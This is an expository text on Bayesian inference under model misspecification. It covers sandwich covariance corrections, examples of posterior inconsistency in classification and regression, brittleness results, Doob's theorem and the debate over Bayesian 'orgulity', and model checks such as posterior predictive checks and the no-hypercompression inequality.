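In regression, the noise can vary with the explanatory variable. Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, fitted a line with constant noise to simulated outcomes whose mean and standard deviation were both 1 + x. The observations at large x were the noisiest and also had the most influence on the slope. With 500 observations, the ordinary 95% posterior interval for the slope covered the correct value 68% of the time, while intervals based on the sandwich covered it 93–94% of the time.

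A regression can also have sampling error without any noise in the outcome. For the curve y = x² again, with 100 inputs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best line has slope 1. The fitted slope varies around this with a standard deviation of about 0.032, because each sample has different inputs. The usual formula, with an estimated noise variance, puts that standard deviation at 0.026. In *Models as Approximations*, Buja and colleagues describe this source of variation and report that robust and ordinary standard errors can differ by any amount in either direction.

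### A narrow posterior, a good estimate and a good model

Three statements are easy to confuse:

- *The posterior is narrow.* This depends on H⁻¹/n.
- *The closest model is well estimated.* This depends on H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n, with the long-run variance in place of V if the data are correlated.
- *The closest model is close to the truth.* This depends on D(p*‖p_θ*), which doesn't involve n.

For 10,000 observations, the examples so far give these values:

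| Data and assumed model | Posterior standard deviation | Actual standard deviation of the estimate | KL divergence of the closest model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 4; assumed 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.81 |
| Normal, variance 0.25; assumed 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Claims of 0 or 5; assumed Poisson | 0.007 | 0.015 | 1.00 |
| Claims of 0 or 1; assumed Poisson | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
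| Sticky coin; assumed independent | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.37 |

With a hundred times as much data, both standard deviations would fall to a tenth of these values, while the divergences would stay the same. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) illustrates this by fitting a straight line to data from a sine wave. As the sample grows from 15 to 250 observations, the posterior narrows around a single line, though no straight line can match the sine wave.

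Agreement between H and V also does not show that the model is right. If every reading is exactly one above or one below the mean, with equal probability, the variance is 1 and the normal model's 95% interval has the correct coverage in large samples, even though a normal distribution poorly describes data that take only two values.

### Replacing the covariance

One repair keeps the posterior's centre and replaces its covariance with the sandwich covariance. Müller's *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (2013) shows that, in large samples, using this "artificial posterior" instead of the original generally lowers the *risk* of decisions about the pseudo-true value, meaning their loss averaged over repeated datasets.

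Suppose the readings in the normal example are payments in pounds, and a fund has to set aside an amount equal to their mean. Each pound short costs nine times as much as each pound left over, so the best choice under any posterior is its 90th percentile. With 100 payments, that is 0.128 above the sample mean under the ordinary posterior and 0.256 above it under the sandwich posterior. The ordinary posterior leaves too small a safety margin, and the sandwich's larger margin lowers the average cost over repeated samples from 0.44 to 0.35, about a fifth.

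Under squared-error loss, the best choice is the posterior mean, so changing only the covariance does not change the decision. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* makes this point about its own regression experiments, where the sandwich correction would leave the squared-error risk as high as before. The correction is useful when a decision depends on the spread, but it can't correct a badly placed centre.

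It also needs enough data to estimate V. In Hoff and Wakefield's simulation with only ten observations, plugging in an estimate of V gave 65% coverage with a flat prior on the coefficients. Their alternative, which averages over the possible values of V, raised coverage to 87%. Adding weak prior information about the coefficients raised it to 95% and made the intervals much shorter, but the test was favourable because that prior was centred on the correct values.

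Computing H and V directly can be awkward in a complicated model. The infinitesimal jackknife instead measures how an estimate responds to small changes in each observation's weight, and *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) applies it to Bayesian estimates. Other corrections average posteriors over resampled datasets, as in *Variational bagging* (2025), or raise the likelihood to a power. However, Jewson warns that a single power cannot in general match the sandwich for every parameter.

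### A correct interval around an unwanted quantity

All these corrections give an interval for θ*, but θ* may not be the quantity anyone wants to know. Freedman makes this objection in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009). If the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the sandwich estimator adds little. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance, but the parameter is probably meaningless except as a descriptive statistic, and the bias may be large.

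The argument does not cover models that are wrong about the noise but right about the target, and Hoff and Wakefield show that there are many of them. In exponential families, such as the normal and Poisson distributions, the closest model matches the true averages of certain quantities, whatever the shape of the true distribution. The closest Poisson model for the insurer matches the true average claim count, but an interval with 64% coverage would seriously understate the uncertainty about that average.

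Freedman's main concern, however, is yes-or-no outcomes, where the objection is much stronger. The probability of a "yes" determines the outcome's whole distribution, so there is no separate noise distribution to get wrong. If the observations are independent and the model gives the right probabilities, the model is correct and H equals V. A real difference between the sandwich and the usual covariance therefore means the probabilities are wrong, and the coefficients may be hard to interpret.

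The vaccine survey shows that the posterior's centre can be wrong even when its spread needs no correction. If the survey's responses are independent draws from the kind of people who respond, H equals V, and the narrow interval around 70% is a good interval for the vaccination rate among such people. But the official figure for all adults was 17 percentage points lower.

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian should base decisions on the pseudo-true value. They remove sampling error by assuming the decision-maker knows the data distribution exactly, and they study models fitted by minimising a weighted squared distance instead of log loss. The quantity of interest, such as an average treatment effect, is defined independently of the model. In the class of priors they study, the posterior for this quantity concentrates on the pseudo-true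 value only when the prior treats misspecification as negligible, and small changes to that prior undo the result. Under such a prior, the decision-maker must keep believing that the error is as small as possible even after the data show that the model is badly wrong.

Suppose two lotteries allocate places on a training course. Comparing winners with losers puts the course's effect on weekly earnings at £10 in one lottery and £30 in the other. A model that assumes the same effect for everyone, and weights the lotteries equally, settles on £20. With enough data, the sandwich interval also shrinks to £20, even though the difference between the lotteries shows that the model is wrong.

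Andrews and colleagues construct intervals that stay wide in this situation. These intervals are also centred on £20, but their width is proportional to the remaining mismatch between model and data, so estimates of £0 and £40 would give an interval twice as wide. The analyst does not have to guess an upper limit on how wrong the model is, an advantage over methods that require one. But the coverage guarantee is an average over priors that treat errors in every direction alike. If both lotteries were open only to people under 25, the two estimates could agree closely but both be far from the average effect for all adults, and the interval would be too narrow.

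## Cases where the posterior misses even the closest model

The sandwich covariance and similar corrections only help if the posterior settles on its target, which is the truth if the model contains it and the closest model otherwise. Sometimes the posterior settles elsewhere or never settles, which statisticians call inconsistency. With independent observations, this happens either because the prior puts too little weight near the target or because a mixture of bad hypotheses predicts so well that the data don't favour the target over them.

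### Too little prior weight near the truth

In the best-known example, the prior seems to exclude nothing. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, consider an analyst who measures a quantity θ many times and knows only that the measurement errors are symmetric around zero. The analyst puts a standard normal prior on θ and a Dirichlet prior on the error distribution. A Dirichlet prior spreads probability over all distributions on the line, and each draw from it is a discrete distribution scattered around a base distribution. The analyst uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, as the base and makes each draw symmetric.

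This prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true error distribution, where neighbouring distributions are those that give similar averages for bounded, continuous quantities. But for some error distributions, the Bayes estimate of θ never converges. If the true θ is 0, the estimate in large samples is close to some number γ with probability near one half, and close to −γ otherwise. The sample mean and median both converge to 0.

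The trouble comes from the discreteness of the draws. Discrete distributions produce repeated values, whereas real measurements from a continuous distribution are all different. In the cases that fail, the estimate from such measurements is essentially the one the analyst would get by assuming Cauchy errors. Suppose half the errors are close to a and half are close to −a. Apart from a constant, the expected log loss under Cauchy errors is then

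$$\tfrac12\ln\bigl(1+(a-\theta)^2\bigr)+\tfrac12\ln\bigl(1+(a+\theta)^2\bigr)$$

If a is above 1, this has a local maximum at 0 and two equal minima at ±√(a² − 1). For a = 2, the minima are at ±1.73, and each extra measurement near +2, beyond the number near −2, multiplies the odds on +1.73 over −1.73 by about 14. The posterior therefore swings between the two values, as it does for the fair coin with two equally wrong hypotheses. Diaconis and Freedman smooth this two-point distribution into a density with its highest peak at 0 and a smaller peak on each side. If the error density has only one peak, the estimate converges.

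Critics objected that the prior doesn't cover this density, because every distribution drawn from the prior is discrete. Diaconis and Freedman reply that the density is in the prior's support, the smallest closed set to which the prior gives probability 1. They add that a Dirichlet prior gives zero probability to any particular distribution, so once a distribution causes trouble, a critic can always find some feature that sets it apart.

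The objection is stronger in terms of KL divergence. A discrete distribution gives probability zero to almost every value a continuous one produces, so its divergence from a continuous truth is infinite, and the prior puts no weight within any finite divergence of the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, attribute the failure to this lack of prior weight. They note that only a different prior can fix it, and that many common priors put enough weight near the target.

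### Classifiers with a constant error rate

In the next example the prior weight on the closest model can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the posterior still abandons it. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, study classifiers, which are rules that assign a label of 0 or 1 to each input. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, and a classifier doesn't supply any. The usual conversion assumes that classifier c gives the wrong label with some probability θ, whatever the input:

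$$p(y\mid x,c,\theta)=\begin{cases}1-\theta & \text{if } y=c(x)\\ \theta & \text{if } y\neq c(x)\end{cases}$$

The analyst then puts a prior on the classifiers and another on θ. For any fixed θ below one half, each extra mistake lowers a classifier's likelihood by the same factor, and the closest model pairs the most accurate classifier with a θ equal to its actual error rate.

The model is misspecified because it assumes the same error rate for every input. Some inputs are harder than others, so the real error rate varies. Even if it doesn't vary with the best classifier's output, other features of the input may carry information about the label that this classifier ignores. If one of the distributions on a countable list like this were true, Doob's theorem would guarantee that the posterior converges to it.

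Grünwald and Langford construct a case with one good classifier, whose error rate is 20%, and infinitely many bad ones. In one version, 70% of the examples are hard. Each bad classifier labels the hard examples at random, independently of the others, and labels the easy ones correctly, so its error rate is 35%.

Measured in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), the good classifier's log loss is H(0.20) = 0.722 per example, where H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ) is the entropy of a coin with bias μ. After 10,000 examples, its total loss is about 7,220 bits. About 7,000 of these examples were hard, so a bad classifier has a 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting them all right. But among the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ or so bad classifiers, there is probably one that did. Its log loss is close to zero, and if the prior falls off slowly along the list, its prior weight adds a penalty of only a little over 7,000 bits. Its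 total is therefore nearly 200 bits lower than the good classifier's. With more data, another bad classifier takes its place, and the gap grows.

The argument works whenever less than 72.2% of the examples are hard, so the most probable classifier's error rate can stay forever as close as we like to half that limit, 36.1%.

Averaging over all the classifiers need not help, even though the bad ones disagree on hard examples. Grünwald and Langford show this with a modified construction, in which 40% of the examples are hard and every classifier, including the good one, is right on half of them. On the easy examples, the good classifier is always right, while the bad ones all err on the same examples, just under 10% of them, so a vote doesn't correct these errors. The error rate of the full Bayes classifier then stays close to 25.9%. Grünwald and Langford suspect that it can be as high as 36.1%,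 but have no proof.

They also prove an upper limit on the Bayes classifier's error rate. Whenever this classifier is wrong, the predictive distribution gave the true label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss was at least one bit. In the long run, the predictive distribution's average log loss per example can exceed the best classifier's by only a negligible amount, so the Bayes classifier's average error rate is at most H(μ). For a best error rate of μ = 20%, this limit is 72.2%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The limit falls below one half only when the best error rate is under about 11%.

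The data and the prior are enough to find the good classifier. One rule that does so picks the classifier c that minimises the training error plus a penalty of √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln m)/2m), where P(c) is the prior weight of c and m is the number of examples. Its error rate converges to the lowest achievable. This penalty is much heavier than the one implicit in Bayes' rule.

A natural repair is to make the model convex by adding all mixtures of the converted classifiers. Grünwald and Langford use three classifiers to show why that can backfire. For each example, one classifier chosen at random is right, and the other two both output the result of the same coin toss. Each classifier is wrong a third of the time, for a log loss of 0.918 bits. An equal mixture of the three has a log loss of only 0.792 bits, so it is the closest member of the enlarged model. But the label this mixture favours is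 the majority's choice, which is wrong half the time. The posterior would now settle on the closest member, but that mixture would classify worse than any of the three classifiers alone.

Grünwald and Langford concede that their learning problem is unlikely to arise in practice. But they checked the conversion with three Bayesians, who all said they would have done the same.

### The 2025 follow-up

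Choosing the most probable classifier is almost the same as using the *minimum description length* principle, which picks the classifier that gives the shortest total code. The code has to describe the classifier and then list where the labels differ from its outputs. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, work out exactly how badly this principle can do. If the best error rate is L*, the worst possible limiting error rate is

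$$1-2^{-H(L^*)}$$

For L* = 20% this is 39.4%, compared with Grünwald and Langford's 36.1%. Their paper gave no upper limit for this rule, and the new paper gives one that matches the lower limit exactly. The rule can do much worse than the best classifier, but it always beats a coin toss if the best classifier does.

Zhu and Srebro's construction doesn't need hard and easy examples. Each bad classifier makes mistakes independently with probability just under 39.4%. The chance that it makes no mistakes in m examples is then slightly above 0.606^m, so identifying such a classifier on the list takes a little less than 0.722m bits, again just below the good classifier's log loss.

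Multiplying the length of the classifier's description by a factor λ penalizes complicated classifiers more, but no fixed λ removes the problem in the worst case. If λ grows with the amount of data m, for example like √m, the error rate converges to the best achievable one. These results apply to rules that choose a single classifier, so they don't determine the exact worst case for the full Bayes classifier.

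### A regression with noise-free points

The classification examples are artificial, but *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017) reports similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression. Grünwald and van Ommen generated up to 50 explanatory variables from standard normal distributions, and computed the outcome as

$$y=0.1\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)+\text{noise}$$

The analyst's model is a set of 51 nested regressions. The smallest contains only an intercept, and each later one adds the next variable. All assume normal noise with the same variance everywhere (*homoskedastic* noise). The priors on the coefficients, the variance and the number of variables are standard.

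In the control experiment, the noise has variance 1/40 and the model is correct. In the other experiment, a fair coin decides the type of each observation. On heads, all the explanatory variables and the outcome are exactly zero. On tails, the data are generated as in the control experiment, but with noise variance 1/20. The average noise variance is still 1/40, so the closest model is the same in both experiments. That model uses four variables, each with the correct coefficient of 0.1, and a noise variance of 1/40.

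The points at zero lie exactly on the correct regression function, so they look as though they should help, or at worst add nothing. Averaged over 30 runs, the results were poor on three measures:

- **Squared prediction error.** Until about 100 observations, the average so far was roughly three times that of the closest model.
- **Model order.** The most probable regression contained far too many variables, instead of four.
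- **Overconfidence.** The actual squared error was larger than the squared error that the predictive distribution implied.

With the correct model, Bayesian inference did very well on all three, and raising the maximum number of variables from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. With the wrong model, the same change made the errors worse and the recovery much slower. A single regression with all 50 variables, which doesn't require choosing a model order, failed in a similar way.

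The outcome doesn't depend much on details. Most other priors failed too. One commonly recommended prior worked when half of the points were at zero, but failed badly when the share was somewhat higher. When the easy points had a little noise of their own, the effect was smaller but persisted. Several non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model, including AIC, BIC and forms of cross-validation, also did very badly on these data. Fixing the variance well above 1/40 avoided the problem, and raising the likelihood to a power well below 1 worked much better.

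Grünwald and van Ommen also cite a preliminary study by de Heide in which standard Bayesian regression overfitted real data on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London. Both datasets appear to have uneven noise.

### How bad models combine into a good forecast

The explanation starts with the fact that the model is not convex. Each regression in it forecasts a bell curve with the same width at every x, but the width of an average of such forecasts can change with x. The predictive distribution is such an average, so it can lie outside the model and be very different from every member.

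Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification *bad* if some mixture of the model's members is closer to the truth in KL divergence than any single member, and *benign* otherwise. A convex model contains its mixtures, so any misspecification of it is benign. Bad misspecification makes failure possible but not certain. For example, the 60% coin is a bad case because a mixture of the two hypotheses matches the coin exactly, but the posterior still settles on the closer hypothesis.

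In the regression, the useful mixture consists of functions that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere. When all the explanatory variables are zero, each function's forecast is its intercept, which the many data points there determine closely. Away from zero, different coefficients give different forecasts, so the average of those forecasts is wide. The mixture is therefore narrow where the data have no noise and wide where they have a lot, and no single member of the model can reproduce that pattern.

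Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose each function in the mixture comes with a noise variance of only 0.0025. Suppose also that the functions scatter enough to give the mixture a variance of 0.15 away from zero, and that their average is off target there by a mean square of 0.10. Treating the mixture as a bell curve at each x gives these values:

| Forecast | Squared error | Expected log loss per observation, in nats |
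|---|---|---|
| Closest model | 0.025 | −0.43 |
| Mixture | 0.075 | −0.80 |
| Typical single member of the mixture | 0.149 | 27.7 |

The mixture has three times the closest model's squared error but a lower log loss, while its members do very badly on both measures. Most of its advantage comes from the points at zero, where a narrow forecast gets a very low log loss. Log loss can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1.

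Such members can keep posterior probability for a while because they fit the past data well. After 100 observations, only about 50 are away from zero, and a regression with 50 variables can pass close to all of them. It then fits these points and the ones at zero with a very small noise variance, and its errors appear only on new data.

One might expect a general guarantee on the predictive distribution to rule this out. Andrew Barron proved in 1998 that, for independent observations, and whether or not the model is correct,

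$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln \bar p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln p(y_i\mid\theta^*)\right]\ \le\ R_n$$

Here p̄ is the predictive distribution, θ* is the closest model, and the forecasts may also use the explanatory variables. The allowance Rₙ depends on how much prior weight lies near θ*. For the coin with two hypotheses, it was ln 2. For the regression, it is about (k/2) ln n plus a constant, where k = 6 because the closest model has five coefficients (including the intercept) and a variance. Apart from the constant, this is about 14 nats after 100 observations, so the allowance per observation soon becomes small.

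Barron's bound limits how much worse the predictive distribution can be than the closest model, but not how much better. If the posterior keeps its weight on bad members, their mixture must forecast about as well as the closest model or better at many sample sizes. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that this is the only way a posterior can fail to concentrate on the closest model when the prior has enough weight near it.

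*Hypercompression* occurs when the predictive distribution has a lower total log loss on the data than the closest model. The name reflects the fact that a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data. A large lead, measured as the difference in total log loss, is very unlikely under a correct model. If θ is drawn from the prior and the data are drawn from θ, the ratio of the predictive probability of the data to their probability under θ has a mean of at most 1. The chance that the predictive distribution leads θ by K nats or more is therefore at most e^(−K). In one run of the regression experiment, the lead over the closest model passed 30 nats at about 90 observations, and the bound for a lead that large is below 10⁻¹³. An analyst can treat such a lead as a warning sign that the model is wrong.

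A milder version can occur even when the model is correct. The predictive distribution converges to the truth, but the posterior spreads its weight over distributions in the model that are each far from the truth and match it only when averaged. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *spurious compression*. The forecasts are good, but a credible set for the parameters is of little use.

None of this harms someone who only wants forecasts with low log loss, for example to compress data. Problems arise when someone uses the posterior to estimate the regression function or its error rate. Low log loss implies low squared error for a single member of the model, but not for a mixture.

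Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example "evilly" and that it doesn't prove inconsistency in the strict sense. With 50 or 100 variables, the posterior eventually recovers and settles on the closest model, as De Blasi and Walker's theorem implies. Recovery is slower with 100 variables, which suggests that with infinitely many the posterior would never recover. De Blasi and Walker's condition fails in that case, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so its failure doesn't prove inconsistency. The difference between slow recovery and no recovery hardly matters to an analyst with 100 observations and 50 variables.

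### Brittleness

Other research examines how far a conclusion can move when the model changes slightly. With a finite number of possible outcomes, it usually moves only a little. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives the example of a bag with 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. Someone draws a coin and gets ten heads in a row. If the other coins actually land heads 49% of the time, the chance that this is the special coin is 92.5%. An analyst who assumes that there are 100 coins and that the others are fair gets 91.2%.

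With continuous outcomes, they prove a more alarming result about models within a small distance α of the original. The distance can be total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. For almost any parametric model and any quantity of interest, the posterior estimates from these neighbouring models cover at least the whole range of values that the original prior allowed, provided the analyst records the data finely enough. This holds for every α above zero and any number of observations.

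Their illustration uses a single reading of ½ on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original model, the distribution shifts from low values to high ones as a parameter θ increases. With a uniform prior on θ, the posterior estimate of the mean is ½. The altered model differs only in a narrow interval around ½, where it divides the density by a billion for every θ below 0.999. This makes the reading almost impossible unless θ is at least 0.999, so the posterior estimate of the mean jumps to nearly 1. A mirror-image change would move it to nearly 0.

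The change is also tiny in KL divergence. With a gap 0.0001 wide and θ = 0.5, the expected extra log loss is about 0.0015 nats. But a reading that falls in the gap incurs a loss of 20.7 nats, and the altered model has its gap exactly where the reading is.

Agreeing on some features of the prior doesn't prevent this. Suppose all analysts agree that the unknown mean is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and they see one reading accurate to within a millionth. The bound implies that some prior consistent with this agreement gives a posterior estimate of at least 0.90.

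Owhadi and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody can put the gap in the right place without seeing the data first. They answer that a worst-case prior always depends on the data, so accepting the objection would mean rejecting the whole practice of checking Bayesian conclusions against a range of priors.

The problem can remain even without priors that look unrealistic because they make the observed data nearly impossible. Owhadi and colleagues show this by limiting how much the probability of the data may vary between candidate distributions. In their example, the analyst estimates the probability that a reading exceeds ¾, knowing only that the mean of the unknown distribution is ⅜ on average. Before any data, the highest possible estimate is 0.5. If every candidate must give the data a probability within a factor of two of some reference value, the highest posterior estimate is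 0.8, and with a factor of ten it is 0.99. A factor of exactly one keeps it at 0.5, but then the analyst learns nothing because the data can't favour any candidate over another. When the limit applies to each observation separately, the problem grows with the sample. A factor of 1.1 per observation allows an estimate of 0.99 after 25 observations.

This answers the second reply fairly well. The first is still persuasive, because a gap chosen before seeing the data will almost always contain no readings. Owhadi and colleagues caution that their theorems concern worst-case bounds, which are not the only measure of robustness. They also point out that small changes made without regard to the data can matter when the truth is outside the model. Moving a little prior weight onto the truth, like the coin analyst's one in a million on 60%, can make the posterior settle there when it otherwise never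 would.

Grünwald and van Ommen think brittleness is "presumably" related to their own findings, but they don't work out the connection. One important difference is that the model and the prior in the regression experiment were fixed before any data arrived, so the reply about adapting the prior to the data doesn't apply there.

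## Checking whether the truth lies outside the model

The posterior doesn't show whether every hypothesis is wrong, because the denominator in Bayes' rule rescales the weights to add up to one however badly the hypotheses fit. If the data had been a thousand times less probable under every hypothesis, that factor would cancel and the posterior would be the same. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the coin analyst is therefore almost certain of the 45% hypothesis, even though 60 heads would be a strange result for such a coin.

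An analyst can add a hypothesis called "none of the above", but must specify how probable it makes the data, because Bayes' rule needs that probability for every hypothesis. Suppose the analyst gives it a prior probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between the hypotheses of a 45% and a 90% chance of heads. If "none of the above" means that every chance of heads is equally likely, its posterior probability after the 100 flips is 18%. If it means a 60% chance of heads, the figure is 65%. Neither version covers a coin whose flips depend on one another. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, warn that such a catch-all generally has a substantial effect on the posterior, even if someone manages to calculate its likelihood.

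### Doob's theorem and the charge of immodesty

A Bayesian also expects, before seeing any data, that nothing will go wrong. Joseph Doob proved this in 1949, and Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full proof. Apart from a technical condition, the theorem assumes only that different values of θ imply different distributions of the data. If nature draws θ from the prior and then draws independent observations from p(y | θ), the posterior concentrates on that θ with probability 1. In other words,

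$$\Pi\bigl(\{\theta:\ \text{the posterior concentrates on }\theta\text{ when the data come from }p_\theta\}\bigr)=1$$

where Π is the prior probability.

In outline, the proof starts from the fact that the posterior probability of any set of hypotheses is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its present value. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. Unlimited data determine the long-run frequencies, and therefore θ, so the limit is 1 if the set contains θ and 0 if it doesn't.

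The guarantee depends on the prior. A prior that puts all its weight on a single value satisfies the theorem, but the posterior fails if any other value is true. Miller thinks this criticism misses the point, because a prior with positive density throughout a finite-dimensional model leaves only a set of exceptions with zero volume. But Miller concedes that we can't use the theorem to tell whether a given value is an exception, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls a major drawback. With infinitely many parameters, the set of exceptions can be very large.

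The coin analyst is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 45% or 90%, and so assigns probability zero to a share of 60%. Gelman and Shalizi point out that a Bayesian whose prior excludes the truth still believes that Doob's theorem applies.

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), argues that this certainty is a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Suppose also that the agent is open-minded, meaning that no finite amount of data settles its opinion for good. We can then choose digits that raise its probability for "periodic" above one half, then digits that lower it below one half, and repeat this forever, so that the agent never settles on an answer.

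Belot proves that, in a topological sense, almost all sequences have this effect on an open-minded agent, yet the agent gives them a total probability of zero. Belot objects that a Bayesian must be certain of succeeding, which rules out "a reasonable epistemological modesty". The objection is not to the failure itself, since non-Bayesian methods fail on this problem too.

One could reply that rational agents shouldn't be open-minded about such questions. Belot finds it odd that rationality would require some finite set of data to settle them. Belot also raises a related problem that affects every prior. A Bayesian who estimates the chance of snow each day is certain that these forecasts will match the long-run frequencies, but they don't for topologically typical weather.

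Other philosophers reject the topological standard. Cisewski and colleagues read Belot as forbidding agents to give probability zero to a topologically large set. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, agree that this demand is unreasonable, because it would rule out treating any coin as fair. A fair coin produces a sequence with half heads in the long run with probability 1, yet the set of such sequences is topologically negligible. But they think Belot's argument needs only the weaker claim that doubt is sometimes permissible.

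Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, accepts this claim and gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian can doubt that the posterior will converge to the truth. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues instead that the worry largely disappears if convergence is taken to be about a large but finite number of observations. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, thinks that standard probability theory can't properly express the idea that some hypotheses are beyond the reach of any finite investigation, and proposes a nonstandard framework.

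Elga's reply seems to answer the charge as Nielsen and Stewart state it. But knowing that doubt is allowed doesn't help an analyst decide whether to doubt a particular model. That requires checking the model directly against the data.

### Posterior predictive checks

The usual place to start is a posterior predictive check, which compares the data with simulations from the fitted model. Gelman and Shalizi describe the procedure:

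1. Choose a *test statistic* T, a number that summarises some feature of the data.
2. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Repeat this many times, and see where the real value of T falls among the simulated ones.

The share of simulated values at least as large as the real one estimates the posterior predictive p-value,

$$\Pr\bigl(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\bigr)$$

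where y is the real dataset and yʳᵉᵖ a simulated one. Gelman and Shalizi generally prefer graphs to p-values, because a graph can also show how the model fails.

For the coin, let T be the number of heads. The posterior puts almost all its weight on the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 45%, so the simulated datasets average about 45 heads, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5. The observed 60 heads are three standard deviations above that average, and only about one simulation in 550 has at least that many. This gives the analyst good reason to distrust both hypotheses, even without having considered a 60% chance of heads.

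These checks use the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it, which weakens them. Suppose an analyst allows any chance of heads and has a prior equivalent to having seen 90 heads and 10 tails. Before flipping the coin 100 times, the analyst expects about 90 heads, so a result of 60 is seven standard deviations away. After updating on that result, the analyst expects 75 heads in another 100 flips, and 60 is only 2.8 standard deviations away. With a flat prior, the posterior moves almost all the way to 60%, so the number of heads can never look surprising.

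A good test statistic therefore measures something that the model doesn't adjust to fit. Suppose the sticky coin gives 50 heads in 100 flips but changes sides only 10 times. A model of independent flips passes any check on the number of heads. But it implies about 49 changes, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a check on the number of changes rejects it decisively.

Statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are too weak to be useful, and some prefer to simulate from a form of the prior. Gelman and Shalizi emphasise that both sides want a way to reject a model without having an alternative ready. They caution that passing a check means little unless a wrong model would probably have failed it.

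With enough data, almost any model fails some check, so it makes sense to choose statistics that bear on the decision. The insurer's Poisson model implies that 61% of households make no claim, but 90% make none. With 10,000 households, that gap is about 60 standard deviations. An insurer using the model would badly misprice a no-claims discount, but the failure does not affect the estimate of the average claim rate.

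### Log loss on new data

Testing the model on data held out from fitting avoids using the same data twice, but the resulting log loss is hard to judge by itself. The 45% hypothesis has a loss of 0.718 nats per flip, and a forecaster who knew the truth would have a loss of 0.673, but the analyst can't work out the second number from the first. The analyst needs a more flexible model to compare against.

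Suppose the reference model learns from the first 100 flips that the chance of heads is about 60%, and the next 100 flips also include 60 heads. On the new flips, the 45% hypothesis has a log loss of 71.8 nats and the reference model has a log loss of 67.3. A model that is more flexible but no more accurate tends to do worse on new data, so a clearly lower loss for the reference model is evidence against the original model.

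In the long run, the reference's lead per observation can't exceed the KL divergence of the original model from the truth. It can easily be smaller, because the reference may have the same fault. For the sticky coin, a reference that also treats flips as independent has no lead, while one that uses the previous flip can lead by the full 0.368 nats per flip.

The predictive distribution can have a low log loss while nearly every hypothesis in the posterior has a high one, as in the regression experiment with noise-free points. It is therefore useful to also compute the average log loss of hypotheses drawn from the posterior. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* reports both scores for one run of that experiment. Hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior scored very badly until about 100 observations, when their score became almost as good as the predictive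 distribution's.

### The no-hypercompression inequality

Hypercompression is a warning sign because, under a correct model, the predictive distribution rarely gives the data a much higher probability than the true hypothesis does. The chance that its log probability is higher by K nats or more is at most e^(−K). This bound is called the no-hypercompression inequality, and its proof takes only a few lines.

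Write p̄(y₁, …, yₙ) for the probability that the predictive distribution gives to the whole dataset, which is the product of its successive forecasts. Its lead over hypothesis θ is the logarithm of the ratio p̄(y₁, …, yₙ) / p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ). If the data come from θ, the mean of this ratio is

$$\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n}p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\theta)\,\frac{\bar p(y_1,\dots,y_n)}{p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\theta)}=\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n}\bar p(y_1,\dots,y_n)\ \le\ 1$$

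where the sums run over datasets that are possible under θ. (For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.) Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative and has a mean of at most 1 reaches e^K with probability at most e^(−K). If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the mean above 1. Since the bound holds for every θ, it also holds when nature draws θ from the prior.

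The proof requires only that p̄'s probabilities add up to at most 1, so it applies to any forecaster who doesn't look ahead. For the held-out flips, the reference beat the 45% hypothesis by 4.5 nats. If that hypothesis were true, the chance of a lead this large would be at most e^(−4.5), or about 1%. A stronger result, Ville's inequality, gives the same bound on the chance that the lead *ever* reaches K, so an analyst can monitor the lead and stop at any time.

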